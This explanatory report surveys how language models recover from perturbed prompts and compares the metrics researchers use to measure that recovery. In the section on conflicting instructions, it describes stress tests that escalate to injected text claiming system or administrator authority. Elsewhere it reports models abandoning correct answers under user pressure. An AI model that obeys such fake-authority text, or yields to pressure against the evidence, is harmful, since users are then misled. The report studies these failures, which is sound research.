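# How language models recover from late, repeated, contradictory or incomplete prompts, and how that recovery is measured

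## What counts as recovery after a perturbed input?

People often return to a chat with a language model after a week, ask the same thing several times, give conflicting instructions, or forget to mention a fact the answer depends on. Researchers study such cases by changing a task's input in one controlled way, called a perturbation, and comparing the model's answer with its answer to the original task. Recovery is the return, after a perturbation, to the behaviour that is right for the task as it now stands. This definition is hard to apply mainly because some perturbations change what the right answer is.

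### What the model reads at each turn

A language model starts from scratch for every reply in a chat. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the interface to its Claude models keeps no memory between requests by default, so the developer's application sends all the earlier messages and replies each time, followed by the new message. OpenAI likewise describes each text-generation request as independent and stateless. Both companies can also store the conversation on their own servers, but the earlier turns still go into the model. When a developer refers to a stored reply instead of resending the history, OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) as input.

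A mistake made by the user or the model in the second turn is still part of the input in the ninth, unless someone deletes it or replaces the history with a summary that leaves it out. If the user asks the model to forget the mistake, it stays in the history along with the request.

Anthropic also lets developers write earlier "assistant" messages that Claude never produced, and experimenters can use this kind of editing to plant errors in a model's history. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. They then rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen share was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, even for large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, which were nearly perfect when the history contained no errors. Qwen3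 models that write out their reasoning before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

When an earlier error in the conversation does harm, the model often repeats it. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on GPQA-D, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. More than 75% of their wrong choices matched an error already in the conversation. Some of those matches are due to chance, since a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options.

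A model can notice an error and still fail to recover from it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a flawed draft solution to the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, and kept only the cases where the model had correctly declared the draft wrong. GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse on these cases than it did without a draft. Nemotron models partly recovered, and some did better on these cases than without the draft.

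### Four kinds of perturbation, four stages of a test

The perturbations that matter here are these:

- A late input reaches the model after a gap. The user returns days later, or sends a correction when the model has already answered.
- A repeated input is the same question or request again, with nothing new in it.
- A contradictory input contains statements or instructions that cannot all hold, in one message or spread over several.
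- An incomplete input lacks a fact without which no single answer is correct.

Lateness differs from the other perturbations because the text need not change. Unless the application adds a date or gives the model a clock to consult, a message sent after a month can be identical to one sent after a minute, and the model has no way to detect the delay. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this case by keeping the record of an appointment and the user's follow-up question the same and moving only a virtual clock. The right reply treats the appointment as upcoming before the date and as "passed-unresolved" afterwards, meaning that the day has gone by and nothing on record shows whether the user went.

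A full test has four stages: a clean run, in which the model does the task undisturbed; the perturbation; a repair step, in which someone tries to undo the perturbation; and a final question, whose answer the experimenter compares with the right one. Shnaidman (2026) followed this plan closely in *Reset Is Not Recovery*. He put each multiple-choice question to a model in a clean conversation, and again in one where the user pushed a fixed wrong answer with growing insistence. For the repair, either the user admitted to having been wrong or the experimenter deleted the turns that pushed the wrong answer. Shnaidman then measured how likely the model was to choose each option. Because the question, the options and the wrong answer stayed the same, a difference between the clean and the final measurement had to come from the conversation. Harmless conversations produced almost no such difference,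 so a longer history alone was not the cause. The seven open-weight models he tested were small, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

Some tests don't need all four stages. When the user only repeats a question, there is nothing to repair, and the last repetition serves as the final question. For a late message, the repair may be to tell the model today's date.

Researchers need to choose what the repair step leaves in the conversation history as carefully as they choose its wording. In one experiment, *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) prompted models to correct themselves right after their first answer, in the same session. The paper acknowledges that this design cannot isolate the prompt's effect, because the model also got a second attempt and could see its first answer. Separating the two effects would require another run that gives the task and the self-correction instruction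 together in a new session.

### Three demands that share the name "robustness"

Engineers usually call a system robust if it keeps working properly despite disturbances. For a chat model, robustness can mean at least three things, and a model can be robust in one sense but not another.

The most familiar criterion is that the model gives the same answer despite an irrelevant change. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines robustness this way, using a score that approaches 1 when small edits, down to a single character, hardly change the model's output. In *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024) wanted voice assistants to respond consistently when a request was paraphrased or contained synonyms or words that sounded like the intended ones. Consistency is a sensible aim when the user's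 intention has stayed the same, but as a general definition of robustness it would give a perfect score to a model that ignored its input.

A model should, however, change its answer when the task has changed. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) made this distinction explicit in CheckList, a method for testing language software. Its invariance tests change a detail that should not matter, such as the city named in a customer's complaint, and check that the output stays the same. Its directional expectation tests make a change that should affect the output in a known direction. For example, if the tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet aimed at an airline, the software must not rate the tweet as more positive than before. Google's commercial sentiment service, as it stood in late 2019, failed 20.8% of the city swaps and 34.6% of the tests with an added insult.

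Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, applied the same idea to chat models that write code. They altered 50 programming problems and ran the models' programs against the original tests, so a pass meant the model had solved the old task. When they swapped a pivotal word, such as "max" for "min", only 54% of the programs from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped passing. The share that adapted to the change is probably lower, since a program that fails the old tests may be broken.

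The same three models passed about 85% of the time even with most of the problem description deleted. Ismailov and Asanova describe this both as tolerance of mostly harmless noise and as robustness where the models should have failed. Both interpretations have some merit. The prompts still contained a descriptive function name, which may be all a programmer needs for a well-known exercise, and replacing it with a neutral name lowered the typical pass rate to 65%. If nothing in the prompt establishes what the user wants, a model can only write the correct program by guessing or remembering it.

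The third demand is to abstain (decline to answer) or ask when the input does not allow an answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models that were leading at the time on 20 datasets of unanswerable questions, including questions with missing details, false premises and outdated information. Larger models were little better at abstaining, and additional training in reasoning, which can make a model better at solving problems, made abstention worse by 24% on average.

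### One train journey, four perturbations

Suppose a user tells an assistant on Tuesday 9 June that she is travelling from York to London on Friday 12 June, must arrive before 11:00, and wants the cheapest ticket. The timetable lists three trains: the 07:30 arrives at 09:25 and costs £48, the 08:30 arrives at 10:25 and costs £62, and the 09:30 arrives at 11:25 and costs £39. On Wednesday she asks, "Which train should I book?" Without any perturbation, the right answer is the 07:30, because it is the cheapest train that arrives before 11:00.

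If she asks the same question five times in ten minutes, the right final reply is still the 07:30. The model may answer more briefly or ask whether something about the answer is unclear, but it would be wrong to switch to the 08:30 because she seems dissatisfied.

If she leaves out the day of travel, the assistant has no timetable to consult and should ask which day she means. Once she writes "Friday the 12th", the right final reply is the 07:30 again. If she never gives the day, the right final reply is still the question, and a model that picks a date for her has failed even if it happens to pick Friday.

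What counts as recovery from the same contradiction depends on how the user resolves it. Suppose she adds that she cannot leave home before nine, and no train meets both that condition and her eleven o'clock deadline. The assistant should point out the clash and ask which condition matters more. If she withdraws the new condition, the answer goes back to the 07:30. If she drops the deadline because her meeting has moved to the afternoon, the answer is the 09:30, at £39.

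The last case is a late message. The user sends Wednesday's question about Friday's trains again, word for word, on Monday the 15th. The correct reply is that Friday's trains have gone, that the assistant has no record of whether she travelled, and that it can look up another date if she needs one. "The 07:30, at £48" was correct five days earlier but is useless now. A late correction also changes the correct reply. If she had written on Wednesday, after getting her answer, that the trip was really on Saturday, the assistant should have started again from Saturday's timetable.

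"The same output as before" therefore works as a test of recovery for the repeated question, the withdrawn condition and the missing day once she has supplied it, but it gives the wrong result for the late message and the cancelled deadline. It can mislead even when the task has not changed. In one of Shnaidman's conditions, the user's pressure stayed in the history, but the model also received trusted evidence drawn from the benchmark's reference answers. Accuracy was 0.929, compared with 0.368 after a plain request to reset, and the average probability of the wrong answer the user had pushed fell to 0.055 below its clean level. A rule that required results to stay close to the clean run in both directions would penalize that improvement.

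### Recovery, persistence and fallback responses

In this report, "recovery" means that a model recovers during a conversation, while its parameters stay fixed. Other papers use the word differently. *Close or Cloze?* (Moffett and Dhingra, 2025) uses it for restoring words that someone has misspelt or disguised. Qiang and colleagues write that their method can "recover" on average 59% and 69% of the performance lost on two voice-assistant tasks, but their method trains the model further.

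Persistence is any effect of the perturbation that is still measurable after the repair step, or at the last turn if there was no repair. It comes in degrees and can exist alongside partial recovery. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model Shnaidman tested, gave the wrong answer an average probability of 0.084 in the clean run, 0.957 under pressure, and 0.356 after the user asked it to ignore the pressure. The request reversed most of the increase, but the wrong answer was still about four times as likely as in the clean run. Recording only the model's first choice would miss part of this effect, because an answer can gain probability without becoming the most likely one.

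A fallback response is a stock reply that would fit almost any prompt, such as a refusal, an apology or a vague request for clarification. It is easy to mistake for recovery because it contains no wrong answer. For example, "Could you give me more details?" looks like a reasonable reply to the traveller who left out the day, but it would suit a question about a recipe equally well, whereas "Which day are you travelling?" is specific to her request. One simple check is whether the model gives the same reply in the clean run, where nothing is missing.

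A reply that only asks a clarifying question may not count as recovery, even if the question is specific. Su and colleagues had an automated judge assess 47 replies that had correctly stopped treating a past appointment as upcoming. The judge rejected six because they only asked which event the user meant and didn't give the advice for the evening that the user had asked for. Yet the scoring rules mention this kind of clarifying question as an acceptable reply. The designer of a test has to decide before the first run whether asking is enough.

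## How are the loss and the recovery put into numbers?

Once a test's designer has decided which answers count as right, each question can receive a mark in the clean run, in the perturbed run and after the repair step. Researchers summarize these three marks in several ways, and the choice of method can make the same results look like a nearly complete recovery or a poor one.

In an invented test of 100 questions, a model answers 80 correctly in the clean run, 60 in the perturbed run and 72 after the repair. In the perturbed run, it gets 26 of the original 80 wrong, but also gets six right that it had got wrong before. The repair recovers 12 of the 26.

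| Clean run | Perturbed run | After repair | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 54 |
| right | wrong | right | 12 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 14 |
| wrong | right | right | 6 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 14 |

### The size of the loss

The plainest measure is the accuracy drop in percentage points:

accuracy drop = clean accuracy − perturbed accuracy

The drop here is 80 − 60 = 20 points, so 20 more answers out of every hundred are wrong. This figure doesn't show the model's starting accuracy. A 20-point drop is a setback for a model that starts at 95%, but it leaves one that starts at 25% close to total failure.

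The performance drop rate expresses the loss as a share of the clean accuracy:

performance drop rate = 1 − (perturbed accuracy ÷ clean accuracy)

In the example this is 1 − 60/80, or 25%. Points and rates can rank models differently. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, stray punctuation, extra context and paraphrases to six multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, fell from 73.97% to 69.95% on average. The much smaller Llama 3.1-8B, given no worked examples, fell from 46.94% to 44.17%. GPT-5 lost more points (4.02 against 2.77), but Llama lost a larger share of its accuracy (5.9% against 5.4%).

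Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, object that the drop rate is asymmetric. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives a rate of 87.5%, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives −700%. The two changes cancel out, but their average rate is about −306%, which suggests that the perturbation greatly improved performance. The rate is also undefined when the clean score is zero and the perturbed score is not.

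This objection matters little for a whole benchmark, where clean accuracy is rarely near zero. It matters more when testers compute a rate for each question from several rewordings and then average the rates. If the model got the original question right, its score can only stay the same or fall. If it got the original wrong and some rewordings right, the rate is undefined and testers usually leave that question out, so the average can never show an improvement.

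The alternative that Ackerman and colleagues propose is Cohen's h, an established statistic for comparing two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin(√perturbed score) − 2 arcsin(√clean score)

The arcsine stretches the scale near 0 and 1, where a difference of a given size is easier to detect statistically. Dividing h by π puts it between −1 and 1. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 then gives −0.5, and the opposite rise gives +0.5. As a rule of thumb, a normalized value is small from about 0.06, medium from 0.16 and large from 0.25.

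These labels can mislead. The fall in the invented test gets a score of −0.14, which counts as small even though the model lost a quarter of its accuracy. A fall from 100% to 80% gets about −0.30, which counts as large, although it is also a loss of 20 answers. The scale reflects how detectable a change is, but a user may care only about the number of errors. Cohen's h is therefore better for averaging over many questions than for describing harm. It also suits right-or-wrong marks better than continuous scores, as the paper acknowledges.

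Ackerman and colleagues tried the measure on seven open models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, perturbing the prompts with typos, odd capitalization, paraphrases and distracting passages. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the accuracy of Llama3-Instruct (70B) fell from 0.37 to 0.33. The average normalized h was only −0.04, but the average of its absolute value was 0.15, because the perturbations raised accuracy on some questions and lowered it on others, and most of these changes cancelled out. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, was very robust but usually wrong, scoring 0.13 on the same questions before and after the perturbations.

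### The share of the loss regained

Aggregate recovery compares the accuracy that the repair restored with the accuracy that the perturbation removed:

aggregate recovery = (repaired accuracy − perturbed accuracy) ÷ (clean accuracy − perturbed accuracy)

In the example, aggregate recovery is (72 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), or 60%. The same formula is standard in interpretability research, where experimenters corrupt an input and then restore part of the model's internal state. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) uses it for this purpose and warns that it becomes unstable when the original loss is tiny. If the perturbation had reduced the score by one answer and the repaired run happened to score three answers higher than the perturbed one, aggregate recovery would be 300%. If there were no net loss, it would be undefined because the formula would divide by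 zero.

Item-level recovery follows the individual questions:

item-level recovery = lost questions that are right after the repair ÷ all lost questions

A lost question is one that the model answered correctly in the clean run and wrongly in the perturbed run. The model got 12 of the 26 lost questions right again, so item-level recovery is 46%.

The two figures differ because accuracy records only the net change. *TIVS* (2026), a paper on models that process images as well as text, expresses the change in the number of correct answers as the number of questions that went from wrong to right minus the number that went from right to wrong. In the example, this is 6 − 26 = −20. Aggregate recovery divides the 12 extra right answers by the net loss of 20, whereas item-level recovery divides the 12 regained questions by all 26 that were lost.

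The numerators match here only because the model kept its six gains after the repair. If the model had regained the same 12 questions but lost the six gains, it would have ended with 66 correct answers, an aggregate recovery of 30% and an item-level recovery of still 46%. If it had regained 20 lost questions and kept the six gains, accuracy would have returned to 80 and aggregate recovery would have been 100%, even though six questions were still lost.

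Gains and losses do cancel on this scale in practice. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) compared models' answers before and after an automatic method rewrote the prompt. On 49 legal questions, the number of correct answers changed by one, but 13 to 17 individual outcomes changed. *ReverseMath* (2026) sorted maths problems by whether a model solved the original, a reversed version, both or neither, based on the majority result over several answers. Several models, including Qwen models, lost some problems and gained others, so their overall scores hid part of the instability.

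Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, report both loss and repair question by question. They took 677 school maths problems and changed only the names or the way numbers were written, for example "5 dollars" for "$5". Mistral-7B answered the original correctly and the variant wrongly in 305 pairs, or 45.1% of the total. The share was 28.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 33.5% for Llama-3-8B. The denominator includes problems that a model got wrong from the start, which limits how fragile a weak model can appear. In the invented test, this convention would give a loss of 26%, while dividing by the 80 questions first answered correctly gives 32.5%.

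Han and colleagues then tried to repair the models themselves. This differs from recovery within a conversation, but the arithmetic is the same. Adding a correction to the internal activations of Llama-3-8B recovered 27 of 222 lost problems, or 12.2%. Editing the weights of Qwen2.5-7B scored −2 out of 180. A count of recovered problems cannot be negative, so this figure must subtract something, presumably new failures, and is not directly comparable with plain item-level recovery.

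New failures are in fact the main blind spot of item-level recovery. A repair could bring back every lost question and damage many others that the perturbation had left alone. Shnaidman covers this case with conditional history contamination:

conditional history contamination = questions right in the clean run but wrong after the repair ÷ questions right in the clean run

In the example this is 14/80, so 17.5% of the questions first answered correctly are still wrong. All 14 are among the 26 that the model got wrong because of the perturbation, but the formula would also count any it got wrong because of the repair.

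*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) uses another convention. In its experiment, a model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution to a maths problem, a second model planted an error in them, and the first model continued from there. The paper reports success after the planted error as a percentage of success without it. By that measure, the invented model has recovered 90% (72/80), but it would have scored 75% even before the repair, because it never lost most of its right answers. The same data can be reported as "90% recovery" or "46% recovery", depending on the convention.

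### Separating the effect from chance

When testers count individual questions as lost or recovered, some of the changes they count are due to chance. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, with or without the perturbation. In a quarter of tests, it will be right in the clean run and wrong in the perturbed run, and the question will count as lost. The model will then answer half of those lost questions correctly on the next attempt, even if the repair does nothing. Testers can estimate this false recovery by running the perturbed prompt a second time without the repair and counting how many lost questions the model now answers correctly.

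*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how repeatable such changes are when a prompt contains material irrelevant to the task. The test randomly splits the measurements into two halves and correlates each question's change in the first half with its change in the second. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same questions changed by corresponding amounts in both halves, and 0 would mean that the pattern was noise. The correlation for GPT-5.5 was 0.62 on MMLU-Pro and 0.35 on HLE, a set of very hard questions. For Mistral-Large-3, it was between 0.77 and 0.90 on four benchmarks. Much of the change is therefore real, but a change in one answer from one run is weak evidence of a real effect, to a degree that depends on the model and the benchmark.

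Open-ended replies raise a further difficulty, since two of them can differ in every word and mean the same. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare whole collections of answers instead of pairs. Their method, distribution-based perturbation analysis (DBPA), has four steps:

1. Collect the same number of answers, k, to the clean prompt and to the perturbed prompt.
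2. Turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compute how similar pairs of answers are. One set of similarities compares the clean answers with each other. A second set compares clean answers with perturbed ones.
3. Calculate how far the two sets of similarities differ. This is the effect size, and it is zero if they have the same distribution.
4. Pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups of k, and calculate the difference again. Repeat this many times and see how often a random split produces a difference at least as large as the real one.

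The last step gives the p-value:

p = (1 + random splits with at least as large a difference) ÷ (1 + all random splits)

If 9 of 999 random splits match or exceed the observed difference, p is 0.01, and chance is an unlikely explanation. The method shuffles whole answers rather than similarity scores. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024), which describes an earlier version, assumed that the scores were interchangeable. The later paper points out that each answer contributes to several scores, so the scores are correlated and shuffling them would not guarantee a valid test.

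Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a medical question and added an instruction to play one of eight roles. The four medical roles, such as doctor or nurse, made no detectable difference to the answers of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The other four roles were a comedian, a robot from the future, a conference reviewer and a child, and they made a detectable difference in five of the eight combinations with these two models. Gemma-2-9B's answers shifted detectably for three of the medical roles and none of the non-medical ones. With 72 combinations of model and role, three or four p-values would fall below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance even if no role had any effect. Rauba and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold when testing many perturbations.

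DBPA is easy to apply because it needs no answer key, but a significant result doesn't show whether the answers became better or worse. Rauba and colleagues address this in a second experiment on advice about heart disease. As in CheckList, some changes should not affect the advice (the patient's name) and others should (a diagnosis of diabetes), and they count how often the test detects each. Phi-3 did best at a 1% tolerance for false alarms, and Mistral-7B did best at 5%.

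A tester could use the same method to measure recovery by comparing the clean answers with those given after the repair. A non-significant result would show only that the test found no shift in the chosen similarity score, which does not prove recovery. With few answers, the test may miss even a large shift. The results also depend on the choice of embedding, and replies recommending the 07:30 and the 08:30 train may have almost identical embeddings although only one is right. Rauba and colleagues also found changes harder to detect in longer prompts, which is a disadvantage when testing long conversations.

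### Difficulty or wording?

A model's mixture of right and wrong answers has at least two sources: some questions are hard however one phrases them, and some depend on the phrasing. Romanou and colleagues separate the two by asking each question in its original form and in many altered forms that keep its meaning. They mark every answer 1 or 0 and split the variance of the marks:

total variance = variance of the questions' average marks + average variance within each question

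The brittleness score is the within-question part divided by the total. A model that gets half the questions right in every wording and the other half wrong in every wording scores 0. A model that gets every question right in exactly half of the wordings scores 1, although both models have an accuracy of 50%.

The calculation gives a total variance of 0.21 for the clean and perturbed runs of the invented test. Differences between questions account for 0.13 of this and the 32 questions whose mark changed account for 0.08, so the brittleness score is 38%. Each of the 26 losses counts as much as each of the six gains, so the score does not show whether a perturbation helped or hurt. A tester also needs the accuracy drop.

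Across 15 perturbations, wording accounted for roughly half the variance in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus. Average accuracy mostly fell by only a few points, but a single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, which matters to anyone who picks a model from a leaderboard.

Because the score is a ratio, it can be high when the total variance is small. Romanou and colleagues found that wording explained over half the variance on MMLU and GPQA. They suggest that many models have reached similar levels of competence on these benchmarks and now differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. Their formula also assumes that the same prompt always receives the same mark. This holds for the open-weight models, where they read the probability of each option directly. But they queried the commercial models through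 public interfaces, and the formula would count any variation in the marks for identical requests as brittleness.

### How severe a perturbation can a model withstand?

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, raises the severity of a perturbation in steps and records the level at which accuracy breaks down. The measures described so far give a single figure for a perturbation, regardless of its severity.

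She started from 100 grade-school maths problems and had a language model generate altered versions in seven families, each with five levels. Six families leave the correct answer unchanged: paraphrase, typing errors, changes of format, irrelevant sentences, on-topic padding and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, and the right response is to say so. Automatic checks, several of them done by language models, had to confirm that each version kept its meaning or, in the seventh family, was unanswerable. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed. A version that was meant to be level 3 but turned out milder was placed in the level it had reached.

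Four models answered all of them: o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4-mini, a small open-weight model. To measure clean accuracy, Golsefid gave each model every original problem three times.

Her Stability score is an average of the marks in which larger changes to the text count for more:

Stability = sum of (mark × size of change) ÷ sum of (size of change)

The size of a change, from 0 to 1, depends on how much the sequence of characters differs from the original. Suppose a model solves two versions with changes of 0.1 each and fails one with a change of 0.4. Its accuracy is 67%, but its Stability is 0.2/0.6, or 33%. When Stability is well below accuracy, the failures are concentrated among the heavily altered versions.

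The Collapse Point is the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's own clean accuracy:

Collapse Point = lowest level k where accuracy at level k < 0.80 × clean accuracy

If accuracy never falls that far, the model has no Collapse Point for that family. All four models had one under conflicting instructions.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Stability under conflicting instructions | Collapse Point under conflicting instructions |
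|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.980 | 0.871 | level 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.943 | 0.740 | level 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.893 | 0.692 | level 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.723 | 0.561 | level 4 |

The conflicts start with a mild suggestion at level 1, followed by a hint to use the wrong operation, an explicit order to ignore something, text that claims the authority of a system and, at level 5, text that claims the authority of an administrator. GPT-4o mini collapsed at the wrong hint, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not collapse until the strongest orders. Phi-4-mini collapsed later than GPT-4o mini despite its lower Stability, perhaps partly because its weaker starting performance gave it a lower threshold (0.58 compared with 0.71).

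Paraphrases and changes of format caused no collapse in any model. Typing errors caused collapse only in Phi-4-mini, and irrelevant sentences and padding only in GPT-4o mini. All four models collapsed on the unanswerable problems, but the five levels there are different kinds of problem, not degrees of severity, so the level at which a model collapsed has little meaning and the results for each kind are more useful. On a four-point rubric for recognizing that a question has no answer, the models scored 0.92 to 0.95 when information was missing. When the problem rested on an impossible premise, the three commercial models scored only 0.07 or 0.08 and Phi-4-mini scored 0.47, even though the prompt included an instruction not to invent an answer.

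Four quite different models all showed the weakness under conflicting instructions, which makes it credible for this kind of task. How serious it is depends on Golsefid's decision to count the answer to the original problem as right whatever the added text demands. That is sensible when the text is a stray hint or a false claim of authority, but a real user who writes "ignore that" may have changed the task. Stability has a related weakness, since it gives a short command less weight than a long one even though the short one can be more disruptive.

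Other features of the study limit comparisons between the models. O4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to return only the final number, while GPT-4o mini and Phi-4-mini wrote out their steps. The study used a single type of task, and no human checked a sample of the automatic judgements. It also has no repair step, so Stability and the Collapse Point measure how well a model withstands a perturbation. To study recovery, a tester could repeat the ladder after a repair and see whether the Collapse Point moves up or disappears.

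### Choosing a measure

Some perturbations need their own measures. For repeated questions, testers can track long-run accuracy, the level at which the share of right answers settles. When a user supplies the needed facts bit by bit, aptitude measures how well a model does in its best runs, and unreliability measures the gap between its best and worst runs. The hysteresis gap is the extra probability a wrong answer still has after the user stops pressing for it.

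| Measure | Question it answers | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop in points | How many more answers in a hundred are wrong? | Clean and perturbed runs |
| Performance drop rate | What share of its clean accuracy did the model lose? | Clean and perturbed runs |
| Cohen's h | How large is the change on a scale that treats rises and falls alike? | Clean and perturbed runs |
| Aggregate recovery | What share of the net loss in accuracy came back? | Clean, perturbed and repaired runs |
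| Item-level recovery | What share of the lost questions came back? | All three runs, matched by question |
| Conditional history contamination | What share of the questions first answered correctly are wrong after the repair? | Clean and repaired runs, matched by question |
| DBPA | Do the answers differ in meaning by more than chance would explain? | Many answers to each of two prompts |
| Brittleness score | How much of the variation between right and wrong comes from the wording? | Several wordings of every question |
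| Stability | How accurate is the model when larger changes to the text count for more? | Perturbations of measured size |
| Collapse Point | At what severity does accuracy first fall below 80% of its clean level? | Perturbations in graded steps |
| Long-run accuracy | Where does accuracy settle when the same question keeps coming? | Many repetitions in one conversation |
| Aptitude and unreliability | How good are the best runs, and how far below them are the worst? | Many runs of the same task |
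| Hysteresis gap | How much more likely is the wrong answer after the repair than in the clean run? | Probabilities of the answer options |
| Four-point rubric | How clearly does the reply recognize that the question has no answer? | Unanswerable questions and a judge |

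## What happens when a message or a correction arrives late?

A message can be late in two ways. The traveller from York may repeat her question after Friday's trains have gone, in which case only the date has changed. Or she may write "sorry, I meant Saturday" while the assistant is still comparing Friday's fares. This correction adds new text and interrupts reasoning based on the old request, so the model has to drop half-finished work. Both cases differ somewhat from one in which a user changes her request or adds facts from turn to turn, because there the model finishes each reply before it reads the next message.

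### Why a gap between messages leaves no trace

A language model does no computation while it waits for the user. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* that the model can therefore estimate how long the user was away only from the new message's length and any times written in it. Length is a poor clue because a user can paste ten pages in a second or spend an hour on one line.

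Models associate length with time. Wang and colleagues showed six models 300 pairs of chatbot replies and asked which reply had taken longer to generate. When the prompt included no times, the models were right in 67% to 92% of cases and mostly gave length as their reason. The researchers then added misleading timestamps that made the longer reply appear to have taken less time. Qwen2.5-7B followed the timestamps in only 27% of cases, while QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, followed them in 99%.

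The questions in that task were explicitly about time. Users rarely ask such questions, so a test is more useful when the right answer depends on a delay that isn't mentioned in the question.

### An appointment that has already passed

The appointment test by Su and colleagues uses synthetic conversations dated 1 March 2026. In one of them, the user books a health check for 9 a.m. on 6 May. The assistant's notes contain the booking, the preparation instructions, an unrelated invitation for another date, and the user's plan at the time to rest that night and try again the next day. The user later asks how to plan the evening, given what the assistant knows. Su and colleagues set the date of this question to 15 days or one day before the appointment, or 30 or 120 days after it.

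They supplied the date in five ways:

- Natural: the prompt contains no date, but the model can call a clock tool.
- Delivered: the user's message begins with the current date and time.
- Forced: the history already contains a completed clock call and its result.
- Relation: a note gives today's date, the appointment's date and whether the appointment has passed.
- User-reference: the user asks for advice as of a named date.

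Five models produced 940 replies. Once the appointment had passed, 59% of the Natural replies (73 of 124) still treated it as upcoming, compared with 24% of the Delivered replies (32 of 132) and 26% of the Forced replies (48 of 188). None of the 189 Relation replies or 69 User-reference replies made this mistake. These counts leave out replies that the automated judge could not label. On the day before the appointment, all 128 labelled replies in the Natural and Delivered conditions correctly treated it as upcoming.

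The averages hide large differences between the models. The table gives the number of replies that still treated the past appointment as upcoming.

| Model | Natural | Delivered | Forced | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 27 of 38 | 0 of 37 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 22 of 26 | 17 of 27 | 21 of 38 | 0 of 38 |
| hy3 | 5 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 0 of 37 | 0 of 38 |
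| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 of 21 | 0 of 26 | 0 of 37 | 0 of 38 |
| qwen3-vl-plus | 25 of 26 | 2 of 28 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 38 |

Qwen3-vl-plus never called the clock after the appointment had passed, and it almost always gave outdated advice. It nearly stopped doing so when it was given the date. DeepSeek-V4-Flash called the clock in 27 of 28 cases but usually gave outdated advice anyway. Putting the clock result into its history barely helped, reducing outdated replies from 21 to 19 in 25 matched cases. Its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, gave no outdated advice in any condition, so not all language models have this weakness.

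In 118 matched cases, adding the date to the message corrected 48 of the 71 outdated replies, an item-level recovery of 68%. It also made five of the other 47 replies outdated. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because when Su and colleagues ran 48 of their test cases repeatedly, the judge gave the same label every time in only 35. The Relation note reduced outdated replies from 73 to none in 123 matched cases, which chance cannot explain.

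### Noting the date and ignoring it

Poor arithmetic is not why the models treat a past appointment as upcoming. When Su and colleagues asked plain questions about dates and intervals, four of the five models each answered at least 69 out of 70 correctly. Those four also show their reasoning, which stated that the date had passed in 342 of the 346 replies given after the appointment. Yet 120 of the 346 replies treated the appointment as upcoming, including 116 in which the reasoning had already stated that the date had passed.

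In the health-check conversation, DeepSeek-V4-Flash called the clock and received the date 5 June. It noted in its reasoning that 6 May was a month ago, but then advised the user to write down the appointment on 6 May at 9 a.m., check the confirmation form and the clinic's location, go to bed early and try again tomorrow. Given the same history and date, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash asked which upcoming event the user wanted to plan for.

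This is possible because a model's written reasoning is more text for it to continue from, and the answer doesn't have to follow from it. The input also includes the notes from March, whose detailed checklist and plan about "tonight" and "tomorrow" are almost a ready-made answer to a question about this evening.

Su and colleagues suggest three possible explanations. The model may interpret "tonight" and "tomorrow" in the old notes as relative to the day of the new question. Its training to be helpful may make it more likely to give a concrete checklist than a reply that offers little. Or it may call the clock as a routine first step that has no influence on the rest of the reply. Su and colleagues did not test these explanations separately, but the first fits the replies that repeated the old plan almost word for word.

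It is puzzling that the Relation note worked, since most of the models had already inferred what it stated. The error also disappeared in the User-reference condition, which made the date part of the request but didn't state that the appointment had passed. Emphasis therefore seems to matter at least as much as information.

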